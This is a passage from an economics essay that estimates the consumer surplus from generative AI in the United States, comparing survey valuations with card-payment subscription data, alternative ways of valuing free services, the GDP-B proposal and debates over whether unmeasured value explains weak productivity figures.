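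Actual consumer revenue is already higher than the supposed limit. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition between AI companies, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $25 billion at the end of February 2026, which is what it would earn in a year at that rate. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of OpenAI's revenue from consumer subscriptions at about 60% in early 2026. At those rates, consumer subscriptions bring this one company about $15 billion a year worldwide.

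The advertising revenue from free users is much smaller. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites an OpenAI announcement that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualized $1 billion by the end of August 2026. Spread over the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in February, this is about 9 cents a month per user, compared with the $1.50 that advertisers paid for each user in the earlier example of three people sharing a chatbot.

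But worldwide revenue is a poor match for American surplus, because American consumers probably pay much less. Egan and colleagues find that 2.9% of US consumers pay for a major AI service, which Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, a news report on their paper, puts at roughly 6 million people. At $20 a month, they would spend $1.4 billion a year. British data suggest a higher figure. The University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* reports that one in 20 British adults has a personal subscription and that British consumers spend £1 billion a year on AI. If Americans spent as much per head, their total would be about £5 billion, or $6 billion to $7 billion. On either figure, American users get more out of AI than they pay for it, even if their surplus is only $16 billion.

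An earlier version of the comparison used American revenue. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion and the US generative AI revenue of the same four companies at about $7 billion. Collis's estimate of a 93% share for users comes from these figures. Both figures cover the US in 2024, but the revenue includes sales to businesses, and the consumer survey does not measure what businesses gain from AI.

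The same mismatch affects the opposite conclusion, that companies now receive more than consumers do. stevenc81 reaches it by comparing a corrected surplus of $25 billion with $80 billion to $100 billion of American AI revenue in early 2026. Much of that revenue comes from businesses. Consumers account for only about 20% of Anthropic's sales, according to Egan and colleagues. The blogger's total also includes what the companies earn abroad, because it adds up their entire revenues.

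Measuring how the benefit is split between users and companies requires producer surplus, not revenue. For a company that spends heavily on computing, producer surplus could be a small part of revenue or even negative.

### Why so few users pay

stevenc81 raises a simpler objection. If the average user values AI at $124.50 a month, why do 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users decline to pay $20 for it? The blogger concludes that either the survey is wrong or OpenAI is charging far too little.

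Card payments show that few Americans pay for generative AI. Egan and colleagues studied 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026, looking for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In April 2026, 2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers had basic plans costing $30 a month or less. Banks that examined their own customers' spending got similar results. PNC found that about 2% of US households pay for generative AI, and Bank of America found about 3%, according to *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026).

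In the valuation survey, by contrast, 25.5% of respondents said they were paid subscribers. Much of this difference arises because the survey covered only AI users, who are 56% of adults under 65, so 25.5% of them is about 14% of all adults. That is still five times the share in the card data, but the survey counts subscriptions paid for by employers, while Egan and colleagues leave out business subscriptions. They also track only four providers, while the survey counts subscriptions to any generative AI tool, such as the image generator Midjourney. Faisal adds that card records may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores.

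A second survey suggests that the 25.5% is not specific to Prolific. Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 22% of consumers in American homes with internet access said they used a paid version of a generative AI tool, some of them through an employer. Surveys therefore seem to measure how many people have access to a paid plan, and card records how many pay for one themselves. Employer plans probably explain much of the gap, though none of these sources shows how much.

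Even a perfect count of subscribers would not reveal how much people value AI, because most providers also offer a free version. Let v stand for what a version of the chatbot is worth to a user per month. Leaving aside the gap between paying and being paid, a user of the free version gives up AI if offered more than

v(free version) − v(no AI)

but buys a $20 subscription only if

v(paid version) − v(free version) > 20

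The carer from the example would pay $300 a month to keep her chatbot. If the free version handles nearly all of her father's forms, the paid version may be worth only $12 more to her, so she will not pay $20 for it. Her refusal is consistent with a surplus of $300. New England Public Media (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's free users could send 10 messages to its default model every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one. That limit would be enough for most of her evenings. The survey gives this account some support, since having a paid subscription raises the median valuation by only $2.90 a month, other things equal.

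Competition also keeps the price down. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all, and that they increasingly treat the services as interchangeable. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the provider, are still paying after a year, and people switch more often around major model releases. According to Faisal, the paper estimates that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%. Even people who value AI highly would be expected to react this way if they could get nearly the same thing elsewhere for less or for free, so the estimate doesn't prove that people value AI little.

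stevenc81's puzzle also rests on the wrong figure for a typical user. On the fitted curve, only about 27% of users would want as much as $124.50, and more than half would want less than $20. It remains true that some 44% of users say they would turn down $20 to go without AI, while very few pay that much to improve on the free version. What nobody can tell from card records is how many would start to pay if every free version disappeared. The answer would be a direct measure of WTP, and it could turn out to be well below the survey's figure without any of the respondents having lied.

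### What blind comparisons of models add

Economists can also learn about value from how people choose between AI models. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used data from LMArena, a public website where people enter a request and receive answers from two models chosen at random. They vote for the answer they prefer before the site reveals which model wrote each one, so their votes depend on the answers rather than the brand.

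Caoui first estimated how much features such as accuracy, length, tone and formatting affect a vote, allowing the effect to vary with the request. For example, people like complex language more in mathematics and coding than in practical advice. He then used these preferences to estimate how much users gained from new models that appeared between July 2024 and July 2025, for a mix of requests like ChatGPT's.

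Surplus per user rose by 38% if people picked the best model for each request, and by 54% if they stayed with a single company. Actual behavior probably lies between the two. For the average user, 61% of the gain came from more capable models, and most of the rest came from answers that better suited people's taste in style and format.

These percentages are useful because they come from choices between real answers, not from hypothetical offers of money. But the votes show only which answer people prefer, not how much they would pay for it. To convert the gains into dollars, Caoui used a figure of $98 a month from Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey work as the value for 2024, which makes the increase $37.40 to $52.90 per user per month. These dollar gains don't independently support the survey's dollar figures, because any error in the $98 carries over in full.

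The results do not fit together well over time either. Adding Caoui's increase to $98 gives a value of $135 to $151 for July 2025, but the survey from that month again produced a mean of $98. Perhaps the surveys were too imprecise to detect the improvement. New users may also have valued AI less than early adopters did and held the average down. Or people may get used to better models and ask for no more money to give up a good chatbot than they once asked for a mediocre one. Caoui's method holds tastes fixed, so it would count the improvement even then.

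### A range of $20 billion to $280 billion

The size of the surplus depends on whether one asks how much compensation users would need to give up generative AI or how much they would pay for it. American users would need between $90 billion and $280 billion a year in total to go without it. The lower figure ignores any valuation above $200 a month, and the higher one includes valuations up to $1,000. $138 billion is a better central estimate than the published $172 billion because it matches the share of people who actually refused $500 to give it up.

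Users would pay less to keep AI than they would accept to give it up, and the amount they would pay is closer to the textbook definition of consumer surplus. Dividing $138 billion by seven and $172 billion by two gives a range of about $20 billion to $86 billion. This range is less certain than the original because it depends on ratios measured for other goods. Both ranges also have an error of unknown size because the survey questions were hypothetical. Facebook users wanted three to four times as much when the offer was real, and if chatbot users behave the same way, even the range of $138 billion to $172 billion is too low. A trial that paid some users real money to stop and charged others real money to continue would reduce the uncertainty more than another large survey of the same kind.

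The full range is about $170 to $2,400 per user per year. Even at the low end, the total value is about three times the highest estimate given above for American consumers' spending on AI subscriptions.

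## Other ways to value free services and enter them in the accounts

The range of $20 billion to $280 billion for generative AI depends on what people say in surveys. Economists can also value a free service from records of how people spend their time, what advertisers pay, what a paid version costs or how long household chores take. For the three chatbot users, whose combined surplus is $317 a month, these methods give values from about $3 to $200, partly because some of them do not measure surplus.

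### Time spent on the service

Using a free service takes time, and Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow based a valuation method on that time in *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006). They noted that in 2004 internet access made up about 0.2% of American consumer spending, while time online made up about 10% of leisure time. Their method treats a person's hourly wage as the price of an hour online, since the person could have worked instead. Better-paid people face a higher price, so comparing their hours online with other people's shows how demand responds to price.

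If the demand curve is a straight line, the calculation is short:

surplus = (hours × value of an hour) / (2 × ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which hours fall when the value of an hour rises by 1%. Suppose the retired man spends 20 hours a month with the chatbot, and the student and the carer spend five hours each. If an hour is worth $20 and ε is 2, their time is worth $600 and their surplus is $150.

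Goolsbee and Klenow used a more detailed model and estimated the surplus from the internet at around 2% of "full income", which includes leisure time valued at the person's wage. That came to several thousand dollars per user, about ten times what they would have inferred from spending on internet access.

The method suits entertainment better than tools. In the example, it assigns $100 of the $150 to the retired man, who would pay at most $2 for the chatbot. If a better model halved the time the carer spends on her forms, her measured surplus would also halve, even though she would be better off.

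### Advertising as one side of a barter

Nakamura and colleagues start from the idea that users pay for free content with their attention and personal data. They treat this as a barter in which both sides have equal value, and they value the content at what it costs to supply. For content that advertising funds, the amount they add to GDP is

advertising revenue − cost of selling the advertising − content that businesses use

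The last item is excluded because business use is an intermediate input. A company website or free chatbot may carry no advertising, so for these the researchers estimate what firms spend on marketing. They count the free version of a chatbot as marketing for the paid one.

American businesses supplied $1,489 billion of free content in 2025 by this method, before the two subtractions. Advertising funded $538 billion of it and marketing the other $951 billion. The three users' chatbot brings in $4.50 a month from advertisers. The researchers assume that a quarter of digital advertising revenue covers costs other than content, which leaves about $3.40 for content. That figure would stay the same if the chatbot became twice as useful but advertisers paid no more.

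To convert dollar values into real growth, the researchers need a price index for free content. Their index for AI content falls by 41% a year from 2022 to 2025. Half of the index is based on the finding that the datasets used to train AI double in size every eight months, and the researchers in effect count each doubling as a halving of the price. With these prices, free content of all kinds adds 0.22 percentage points a year to GDP growth over the period. This growth figure is much less certain than the dollar total, because nobody knows whether a model trained on twice the data gives answers that are twice as good.

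### The price of a paid version

Many free services have a paid version with a visible price. In The Productivity Institute's *Measuring the value of free digital goods*, the economist John Lourenze Poquiz uses that price, after removing the part that pays for premium features. He separates the two with a hedonic regression, which compares the prices and features of many products to estimate how much each feature adds:

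value of free version = price of paid version − value of premium features

If a chatbot plan costs $20 and its premium features account for $12 of that, the free version is worth $8 per user, or $24 for three users. Poquiz estimates that three kinds of free digital service were worth between £7 billion and £25.4 billion to British households in 2020. The same households spent £28.6 billion on communications.

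A single price does not reflect the differences between users. The retired man would stop using the chatbot if it cost $8, while the carer would still get $292 more in value than the price. The method estimates what a free service would add to consumer spending if everybody paid for it and nobody stopped using it, which is neither consumer surplus nor a revenue forecast.

Poquiz considers his approach fully consistent with national accounting, and statisticians do use market rents to value owner-occupied housing. But the United Nations draft chapter on digitalization values free software from governments and nonprofits at production cost, even when a similar commercial product has a price.

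### Household time saved

The carer's form-filling is work, though nobody pays her for it. Economists who study households apply a "third-party criterion", under which an activity is production if a person could in principle have somebody else do it. The form-filling meets this criterion because she could hire someone to do it. The retired man's crosswords do not, because the purpose is to solve them himself.

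Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, argue for measuring what AI does to this unpaid production. Economists usually value it at the wage of someone who does the same work for pay, so the gain would be

value of time saved = hours saved × market wage for the task

If the chatbot saves the carer ten hours a month and a hired helper costs $20 an hour, her gain is $200 a month. The student gains nothing, because her old grammar checker was just as quick.

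Coyle and colleagues compare what people discuss with Google's Gemini to how Americans spend their time, but do not give a dollar total for AI. People use Gemini disproportionately for education, household management and access to services such as banking, and much less for cooking and housework. The share of conversations about government and civic obligations is several orders of magnitude higher than the share of time people spend on them.

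That fits the carer's case well, but the share of conversations doesn't measure how many hours people saved. To put a dollar figure on the gain, researchers would have to time the same tasks with and without AI. Even then they would miss improvements in quality, such as a healthier weekly menu that takes just as long to plan.

### Resources used and benefits received

| Method | Monthly value for the three users | What it measures |
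|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $317 | Benefit to the users |
| Household time saved | $200 | Cost of hiring someone to do the same work |
| Time spent | $150 | Benefit, inferred from hours of use |
| Price of a paid version | $24 | What the service might sell for |
| Barter | $3.40 | Resources used to supply it |

The numbers are invented, but a gap like this is normal. A chatbot company can serve the carer for a dollar because one model serves millions of people, and what it spends on her has no particular connection to what her evenings are worth. In the conference talk *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) likewise says that advertising revenue is generally not proportional to consumer surplus. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) therefore treats the barter value as a first benchmark, which consumers' own valuations may well exceed.

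Even a single method can give answers that differ 22-fold, depending on the hourly rate used to value people's time. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that Americans spent 76 billion hours in 2016 creating unpaid online content, such as posts and videos. At a professional programmer's pay, that time was worth $2.5 trillion, and at the average wage $1.5 trillion. Television viewers in effect receive $1.48 of programming for each hour of commercials they watch, and at that rate the time was worth only $113 billion.

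Totals can also be similar by coincidence. Brynjolfsson's talk values ten popular digital services at $1.29 trillion a year to American users, which is close to the barter figure of $1.489 trillion. But the barter figure also covers newspapers, broadcasting and corporate websites, and it includes content that businesses use.

### How GDP-B turns a free service into growth

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a companion to GDP that adds the benefits people get from new and free goods. An earlier version (2019) works through the case of Facebook.

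A growth rate compares two years, but a new service has no price in the earlier one. The researchers instead use a reservation price, a price so high that nobody would use the service. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so they treat it as if it had been on sale that year at its reservation price, with no customers.

GDP-B values the increase in users at the average of the earlier and later prices. Let n be the number of users in the later year, w the value of the service to each of them, and R the reservation price, with both amounts in the later year's dollars. The gain is

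½ × (R + w) × n = w × n + ½ × (R − w) × n

For something people buy, w is the market price, so w × n is spending, which GDP already includes. The rest is consumer surplus. GDP includes neither part for a free service.

For w, the researchers used the median compensation Facebook users wanted in 2016 and 2017, $42.17 a month or $506 a year. Facebook had 202 million American users in 2017, so w × n is $102 billion. They put the reservation price at $2,152 in 2003 dollars, or about $2,800 in 2017 dollars, which makes the other term about $231 billion. Dividing each term by 2003 GDP, about $15 trillion in 2017 dollars, gives that term's contribution to growth.

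| | Amount | Growth over 14 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Total income" method: w × n | $102 billion | 0.68 points | 0.05 points |
| Reservation-price method: ½ × (R − w) × n | $231 billion | 1.54 points | 0.11 points |

Official growth of 1.83% a year becomes 1.87% with the total-income method and 1.91% with the reservation price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as alternatives, but their formula for the gain adds the two amounts together. The paper does not calculate that sum, which would be 2.22 points, or about 0.16 a year.

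The reservation price is the least reliable number in the calculation. The researchers fitted a straight line to the share of people who kept Facebook at each price and extended it until the share reached zero, at about $233 a month in 2017 dollars. Yet more than a fifth of respondents valued Facebook at over $1,000. The researchers left the $1 and $1,000 offers out of the fit because a few careless answers at the extremes can shift the line a long way. Including those offers raises the reservation price to $8,126 and annual growth to 2.20%. The economist Jerry Hausman's work on a new breakfast cereal suggests a reservation price of only twice the current value. For Facebook that is $780, which would reduce the contribution to about 0.02 points a year.

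The total-income method needs no reservation price. But it uses the median instead of the much higher mean, so the $102 billion estimate is probably too low if one takes the survey answers at face value.

A free service adds to GDP-B growth only when it arrives, improves or gains users. If Facebook had stayed as valuable after 2017, it would have kept the level of GDP-B higher without adding to later growth. Improvements can add more to growth than new services do. According to the abstract of the 2025 article, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025), better smartphones added about 0.63 percentage points a year to GDP-B growth, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for Facebook.

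*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, objects that adding the surplus from a few successful products makes the comparison with GDP growth unreliable. People may have lost surplus on other products over the same years, and GDP-B would miss that loss unless someone surveyed those products too. If Facebook users gave up magazines they used to enjoy, part of the $231 billion replaces an older benefit.

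Brynjolfsson's team is trying to meet this objection with a much larger survey of about 33,000 respondents. It covers digital items and 264 traditional ones, from eggs to health insurance. In preliminary results, the surplus from 24 digital categories totals $900 a month, around 18% of average American income. The total accounts for substitution within a category, such as between two map apps, but not between categories, such as social media and news.

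### What the 2025 rulebook records

The 2025 System of National Accounts keeps the basic framework of the United Nations' 2008 version but takes more account of well-being and sustainability. It leaves free services out of core GDP. An optional extended account uses production cost to value the free services households receive, which would be $3 a month for the three users' chatbot.

The draft chapter gives data a larger role by treating data that a firm will use in production for more than a year as an asset, valued at the cost of collecting, organizing and storing it. If a chatbot company spends $1 million turning conversations into a lasting training dataset, GDP includes $1 million of investment. If the company spends the same amount on browsing records that it uses for a month to target advertisements, the spending counts as an intermediate input and does not raise GDP. The UN Statistics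 Division lists data among the changes that may have a more significant impact.

According to the draft chapter, users who agree to data collection are not engaging in production, and any money a company pays for their permission counts as rent. In the barter method, however, households earn an imputed income (a money value for a benefit they receive without payment) by supplying attention and data. Nakamura and colleagues say their method needs no major conceptual change to the 2025 rules, but for personal data at least, that is hard to reconcile with the chapter.

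The drafters describe household use of free platforms as a major element of the welfare gains from digital technology. They object to including those gains mainly because two statistical offices could get very different results from different assumptions, as the range of reservation prices for Facebook illustrates. They also distinguish making a product from getting more out of it. If a search engine helps the carer find a better wheelchair for the same money, her father's life improves, but the factory has not produced any more.

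An exception is a free product that directly replaces something people used to buy. When a free chatbot replaces the student's $12 grammar checker, the same spending buys more than before, and statisticians can in principle record a fall in prices. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* raises the possibility of including consumers' valuations in the price index more generally. That would raise real GDP without changing GDP in dollars, but it would require the same disputed valuations.

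Keeping surplus out of GDP also protects the figures governments use to judge their finances. Adding $102 billion for Facebook would have raised American GDP in 2017 by about half a percent and lowered the ratio of public debt to GDP, without giving the Treasury any more money to repay the debt.

### Choosing a measure

A tax assessment needs an amount that an inspector can check and a taxpayer can dispute. Advertising revenue and production costs meet this test because they appear in company accounts, and the price of a paid plan meets it because it is published. A choice experiment estimates how valuations vary across a population, but it cannot establish what the carer owes. Users would also have a reason to understate their valuations once their tax depended on their answers. Using the price of a paid plan as the tax base would assess the retired man on $8 for something worth $2 to him.

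A welfare dashboard is a set of indicators that a government publishes alongside GDP. Measuring benefit matters more here than precision, so choice experiments and household time are the most suitable methods, with a range given for each figure. The two figures should be shown separately rather than added together, because the carer's $300 already includes what her ten hours are worth to her.

A growth statistic has to be comparable from one year to the next, and with the rest of GDP. The barter method is comparable with the rest of GDP because it values free content at cost, though its results for AI depend heavily on the price index. GDP-B would capture more of what users gain. Brynjolfsson's team wants to publish it annually and eventually every quarter, but its surveys would first have to become much more precise. The 95% confidence interval for Facebook's median value runs from $32.53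 to $54.47 a month, which is too wide to reliably detect a 5% change in a year.

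## Whether unmeasured value explains weak productivity figures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American businesses had been buying computers for about two decades, yet labor productivity, or output per hour of work, was growing more slowly than before. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applies this puzzle, known as Solow's paradox, to AI.

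A widely used technology can fail to raise measured productivity because its gains are still small, or large but slow to arrive. People may also already enjoy gains that statisticians do not record, like the $317 of surplus from the three users' chatbot. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists another possibility, that the gains are concentrated and people spend much of their effort capturing or protecting them. Which explanation is right affects how much money a government can expect to share, and when.

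### Gains that arrive late

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson start from the idea of a general purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, which spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Firms get little out of such a technology until they reorganize their work around it. Manufacturers took a generation to benefit much from electrification because they had to rethink the layout of their factories.

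The cost of reorganizing a firm is mostly the wages paid to staff while they learn new skills and design new procedures. The results last for years, so this spending is investment, but the national accounts largely treat it as a running cost. Suppose an insurance company has 100 employees and produces $10 million of services a year. It buys an AI system, and for a year ten of its employees build a new claims process instead of handling claims.

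| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per employee | True output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Redesign | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| After | $10.4 million | None | $104,000 | $104,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10% in the redesign year, although the company has made a lasting asset that cost $1 million. When the ten employees return to claims, recorded productivity rises by 16%, while the true increase is 4%.

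Economists also track total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital cannot explain:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × labor growth)

In the example, the extra $400,000 a year is the return on the new process. A complete count of the company's capital would include the process and attribute the 4% to it. Official figures omit the process, so the 4% looks like an unexplained gain in efficiency. The error in measured productivity is therefore negative at first and positive later, roughly tracing a J over time.

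Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, and the excess rises with the amount of computer equipment it owns, they treat the excess as the value of training and procedures that came with the computers. With this correction, they find that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They describe the effect of AI at that time as small but growing. The method assumes that firms are competitive and share prices are correct. It would overstate the hidden investment if share prices reflected expected monopoly profits or excessive optimism, and both are current concerns about AI companies.

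The history of electrification gives the delay account some support. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017), Syverson said electrification brought two decades of oddly slow productivity growth, then a decade of acceleration, another slowdown and a second wave. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to take five to eight years to show up, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer has spent ten years building an AI company, so he has an interest in the answer.

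### Gains that nobody records

Zero prices are only one reason statisticians might miss output. Feldstein's *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income, and Productivity* describes how official statisticians handle improvements to products that do have a price. They ask the producer whether the product has changed, and they often measure the improvement by how much it added to the cost of production. If engineers make a program twice as useful at no extra cost, this method records no improvement.

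Government services are an extreme case because GDP values them at what they cost to provide. A benefits office that used AI to answer twice as many letters with the same staff would add nothing to measured output. Feldstein concludes that the official growth rate is at best a lower bound on the true one.

But even if official figures are a lower bound on true growth, that does not explain why growth slowed. Official figures show American labor productivity growing by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. If statisticians missed one percentage point a year in both periods, true growth fell from 3.8% to 2.3%, the same drop of 1.5 points. Unmeasured growth could account for the whole slowdown only if statisticians missed much more of it after 2004 than before. Feldstein says that the understatement is an old problem and that his paper is not about the recent slowdown.

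### How much output would have to be missing

Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculates how large the unrecorded gains would need to be. Productivity growth fell by 0.395 percentage points a quarter after 2004. Over the 44 quarters to the end of 2015 this compounds to 19%:

1.00395⁴⁴ ≈ 1.19

With GDP at $18 trillion, 19% is $3.4 trillion a year. Official productivity figures leave out government and some other sectors, so Syverson uses a cautious $3 trillion, or $9,300 per American. To fill the gap, consumer surplus must have grown by the full $9,300 per person since 2004.

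Syverson then looks for surplus of that size in earlier research. Estimates from four studies of broadband, updated to 2015, range from $17 billion to $132 billion a year. The Goolsbee and Klenow method, which values the time people spend online, produces by far the largest estimate. Syverson applies it generously, treating 10.8 hours a day as leisure and valuing each hour at the average after-tax wage of about $22. The resulting increase in surplus since 2004 is $863 billion, still less than a third of the missing output.

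Choice experiments published since then give larger values, such as a median of $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, but people already had search engines in 2004. The GDP-B estimates are more useful here because they measure growth. Facebook and better smartphones together add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly half of the 1.5-point slowdown. But this makes the slowdown smaller only if statisticians missed less growth between 1995 and 2004, when email, web search and mobile phones were spreading.

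Syverson also asks what the missing $3 trillion would imply for the industries that supposedly produced it. Real output in a broad group of these industries, including computer manufacturing, software, telecommunications, broadcasting and film, rose by 70% between 2004 and 2015. If they had also produced the missing output, the increase would have been about 440%.

Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 OECD countries Syverson examined, with Spain the exception. If the figures were missing growth from free digital services, the measured slowdown should be larger where more people are online, but he found no relationship between the slowdown and broadband access or the size of a country's digital industries. This evidence is limited because the broadband comparison covers only 25 countries, and within its margin of error, a country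 with 30 percentage points more broadband coverage could still have slowed by an extra half a percentage point a year.

The gap between measured national income and measured output is weaker evidence for the measurement account than it first seemed. National income should equal national output, but measured income exceeded measured output after 2004, as it might if companies paid staff to make things they then gave away. However, Syverson found that the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom. The share of income going to employees also fell after 2004 while the share going to profits rose, the reverse of what one would expect if companies were paying people to make free products.

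### When the errors were largest

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) compare the periods before and after 2004, correcting the official figures for known errors in both. They use better price indexes for computers and communications equipment, rougher corrections for software and specialized equipment, and estimates of spending on training, branding and organization. They also adjust for internet quality, online shopping, globalization and fracking.

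| Labor productivity growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Equipment, software and intangibles | +0.49 | +0.18 | |
| Other corrections | about −0.10 | about +0.10 | |
| Corrected figures | about 3.65 | about 1.72 | about 1.93 |

The corrections raise measured productivity growth both before and after 2004 but make the slowdown slightly larger. Official prices for computers became less accurate after 2004, but by then the United States was making far fewer computers. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so an error of the same size in their prices distorted measured growth much less.

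The slowdown also appears in industries where output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade. Hard-to-measure services grew as a share of the economy, but Byrne and colleagues find that holding each industry's share at its 1987 level makes almost no difference to the slowdown.

Their results also count against the delay account. The spending on training and organization that they add is the kind of hidden investment that produces a J-curve, but counting it raises labor productivity growth by 0.11 points before 2004 and lowers it by 0.01 points afterwards, which makes the slowdown larger. The share-price method gives hidden investment a bigger role. The rise from 11.3% to 15.9% between 2004 and 2017 amounts to about 0.3 points a year, while official total factor productivity growth fell by about 1.3 points. Even if there had been no hidden investment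 before 2004, it would explain only about a quarter of the fall.

Byrne and colleagues argue that most of the value of free services does not belong in a productivity figure. A family that buys a soccer ball combines it with its own time to produce an afternoon in the park, and only the ball is market output. They see an evening on YouTube the same way. Such gains make people better off without making businesses more productive. One estimate they cite, based on time spent online, would add about 0.3 points a year if it counted as business output, which is also too little to offset the slowdown.

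The post-2004 productivity slowdown was therefore mostly real. Free services may have made it less harmful than the official figures suggest, but the findings of both papers rule out that they fully made up for it.

### AI and recent productivity figures

The puzzle is different for AI because American productivity has not been especially weak since chatbots appeared. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, puts growth at 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, close to the rate of the 1995–2004 boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in March 2026 that growth over the current business cycle had averaged 2.2%. Growth then slowed to an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026).

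*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far. It also finds that the recent acceleration, which began within months of ChatGPT's release, probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and fewer would have used it in 2023. The economists nevertheless think that large and lasting effects are likely, since AI has all the features of a general purpose technology. Their assessment was mostly completed in June 2026.

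Counting unmeasured value would raise growth figures a little. In the surveys behind the $172 billion estimate, users' surplus rose by about $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so counting the increase would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth. If users would pay only a seventh of what they would accept to give AI up, valuing the increase at what they would pay reduces the addition to 0.03 points.

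In *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*, the economist Brad DeLong predicts that AI will bring users a large surplus but only tiny gains in measured GDP, despite huge investment. His post reprints an argument by the writer Dan Davies about Google's planned AI search box, which Davies likes but would not pay for. Davies argues that a better search engine would add very little to revenue, because Google already charges advertisers as much as it can, and when people spend more time on Google, other sites lose the chance to show them ads.

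Davies also explains why a company would still invest. Suppose it earns profits of $100 and would earn only $50 if a rival had better AI. An investment that keeps profits at $90 makes sense for the company, even though its profits fall. Syverson's list includes this kind of wasteful guarding of gains. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence similarly thinks AI's economic transformation may barely appear in the statistics.

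DeLong's prediction fits web search much better than AI used at work. He sees no one who can charge consumers or businesses much for these services, but Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Even free AI can raise measured productivity. If an accountant uses a free chatbot to finish a client's tax return in three hours instead of five, her measured output stays the same while her hours fall. The gain goes unmeasured when the client uses the chatbot to do the return at home, or when the work is done in a government office. DeLong could still be right if household use matters most, and he concedes that he may be missing something big.

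### What each explanation means for tax revenue

Existing taxes eventually capture delayed gains, but revenue falls first. The insurance company's profit falls by $1 million in the redesign year, so a 25% profit tax collects $250,000 less. The tax then collects $100,000 more each year, so the government takes two and a half years to recover the loss. With thousands of firms reorganizing at once, a scheme with fixed payments from the start would need borrowing or money from other taxes. Paying out a fixed share of the extra revenue would avoid the borrowing, but people would receive very little in the early years, when some may be losing their jobs.

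Unmeasured surplus may never enter a tax base. If the $67 billion increase in surplus had been wages and profits taxed at 25%, governments would have collected about $17 billion. Because users received it as free or cheap help, governments collected nothing on it directly. Some of it could become taxable later if users spend the time they save on paid work or if providers charge more.

If the gains are small, there is little to share by any method. A government could still tax AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, but the money would come out of income that somebody already had. Revenue would be worse if companies are spending to defend their market positions. In Davies's example, users get a better search engine, but a 25% tax on profits brings in $22.50 instead of $25, even before the company deducts the cost of its investment.

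Each of these explanations can be true for different people. The insurer's gains arrive late, the carer's are not recorded in the accounts, and the retired man with his crosswords gains very little. A revenue forecast based on one explanation for all of AI would be wrong for at least some people.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The headline productivity figure is too noisy to settle the matter. Official statisticians first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%, and then cut it to 1.8%, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*. A revision of a full percentage point is several times the effect that one would be looking for. More detailed data would be more useful:

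| Data | If gains are small | If gains are delayed | If gains are unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour at firms that reorganized early around AI | Little change | A fall, then a rise above other firms | Little change where output is hard to count |
| Staff hours spent on training and redesign | Few | Many at first, then fewer | No clear pattern |
| Household hours spent on forms, study and errands | Little change | Little change at first | A clear fall, or better results in the same time |
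| What users pay to keep AI in trials with real money | Little | Little at first, then more | A lot, and rising |

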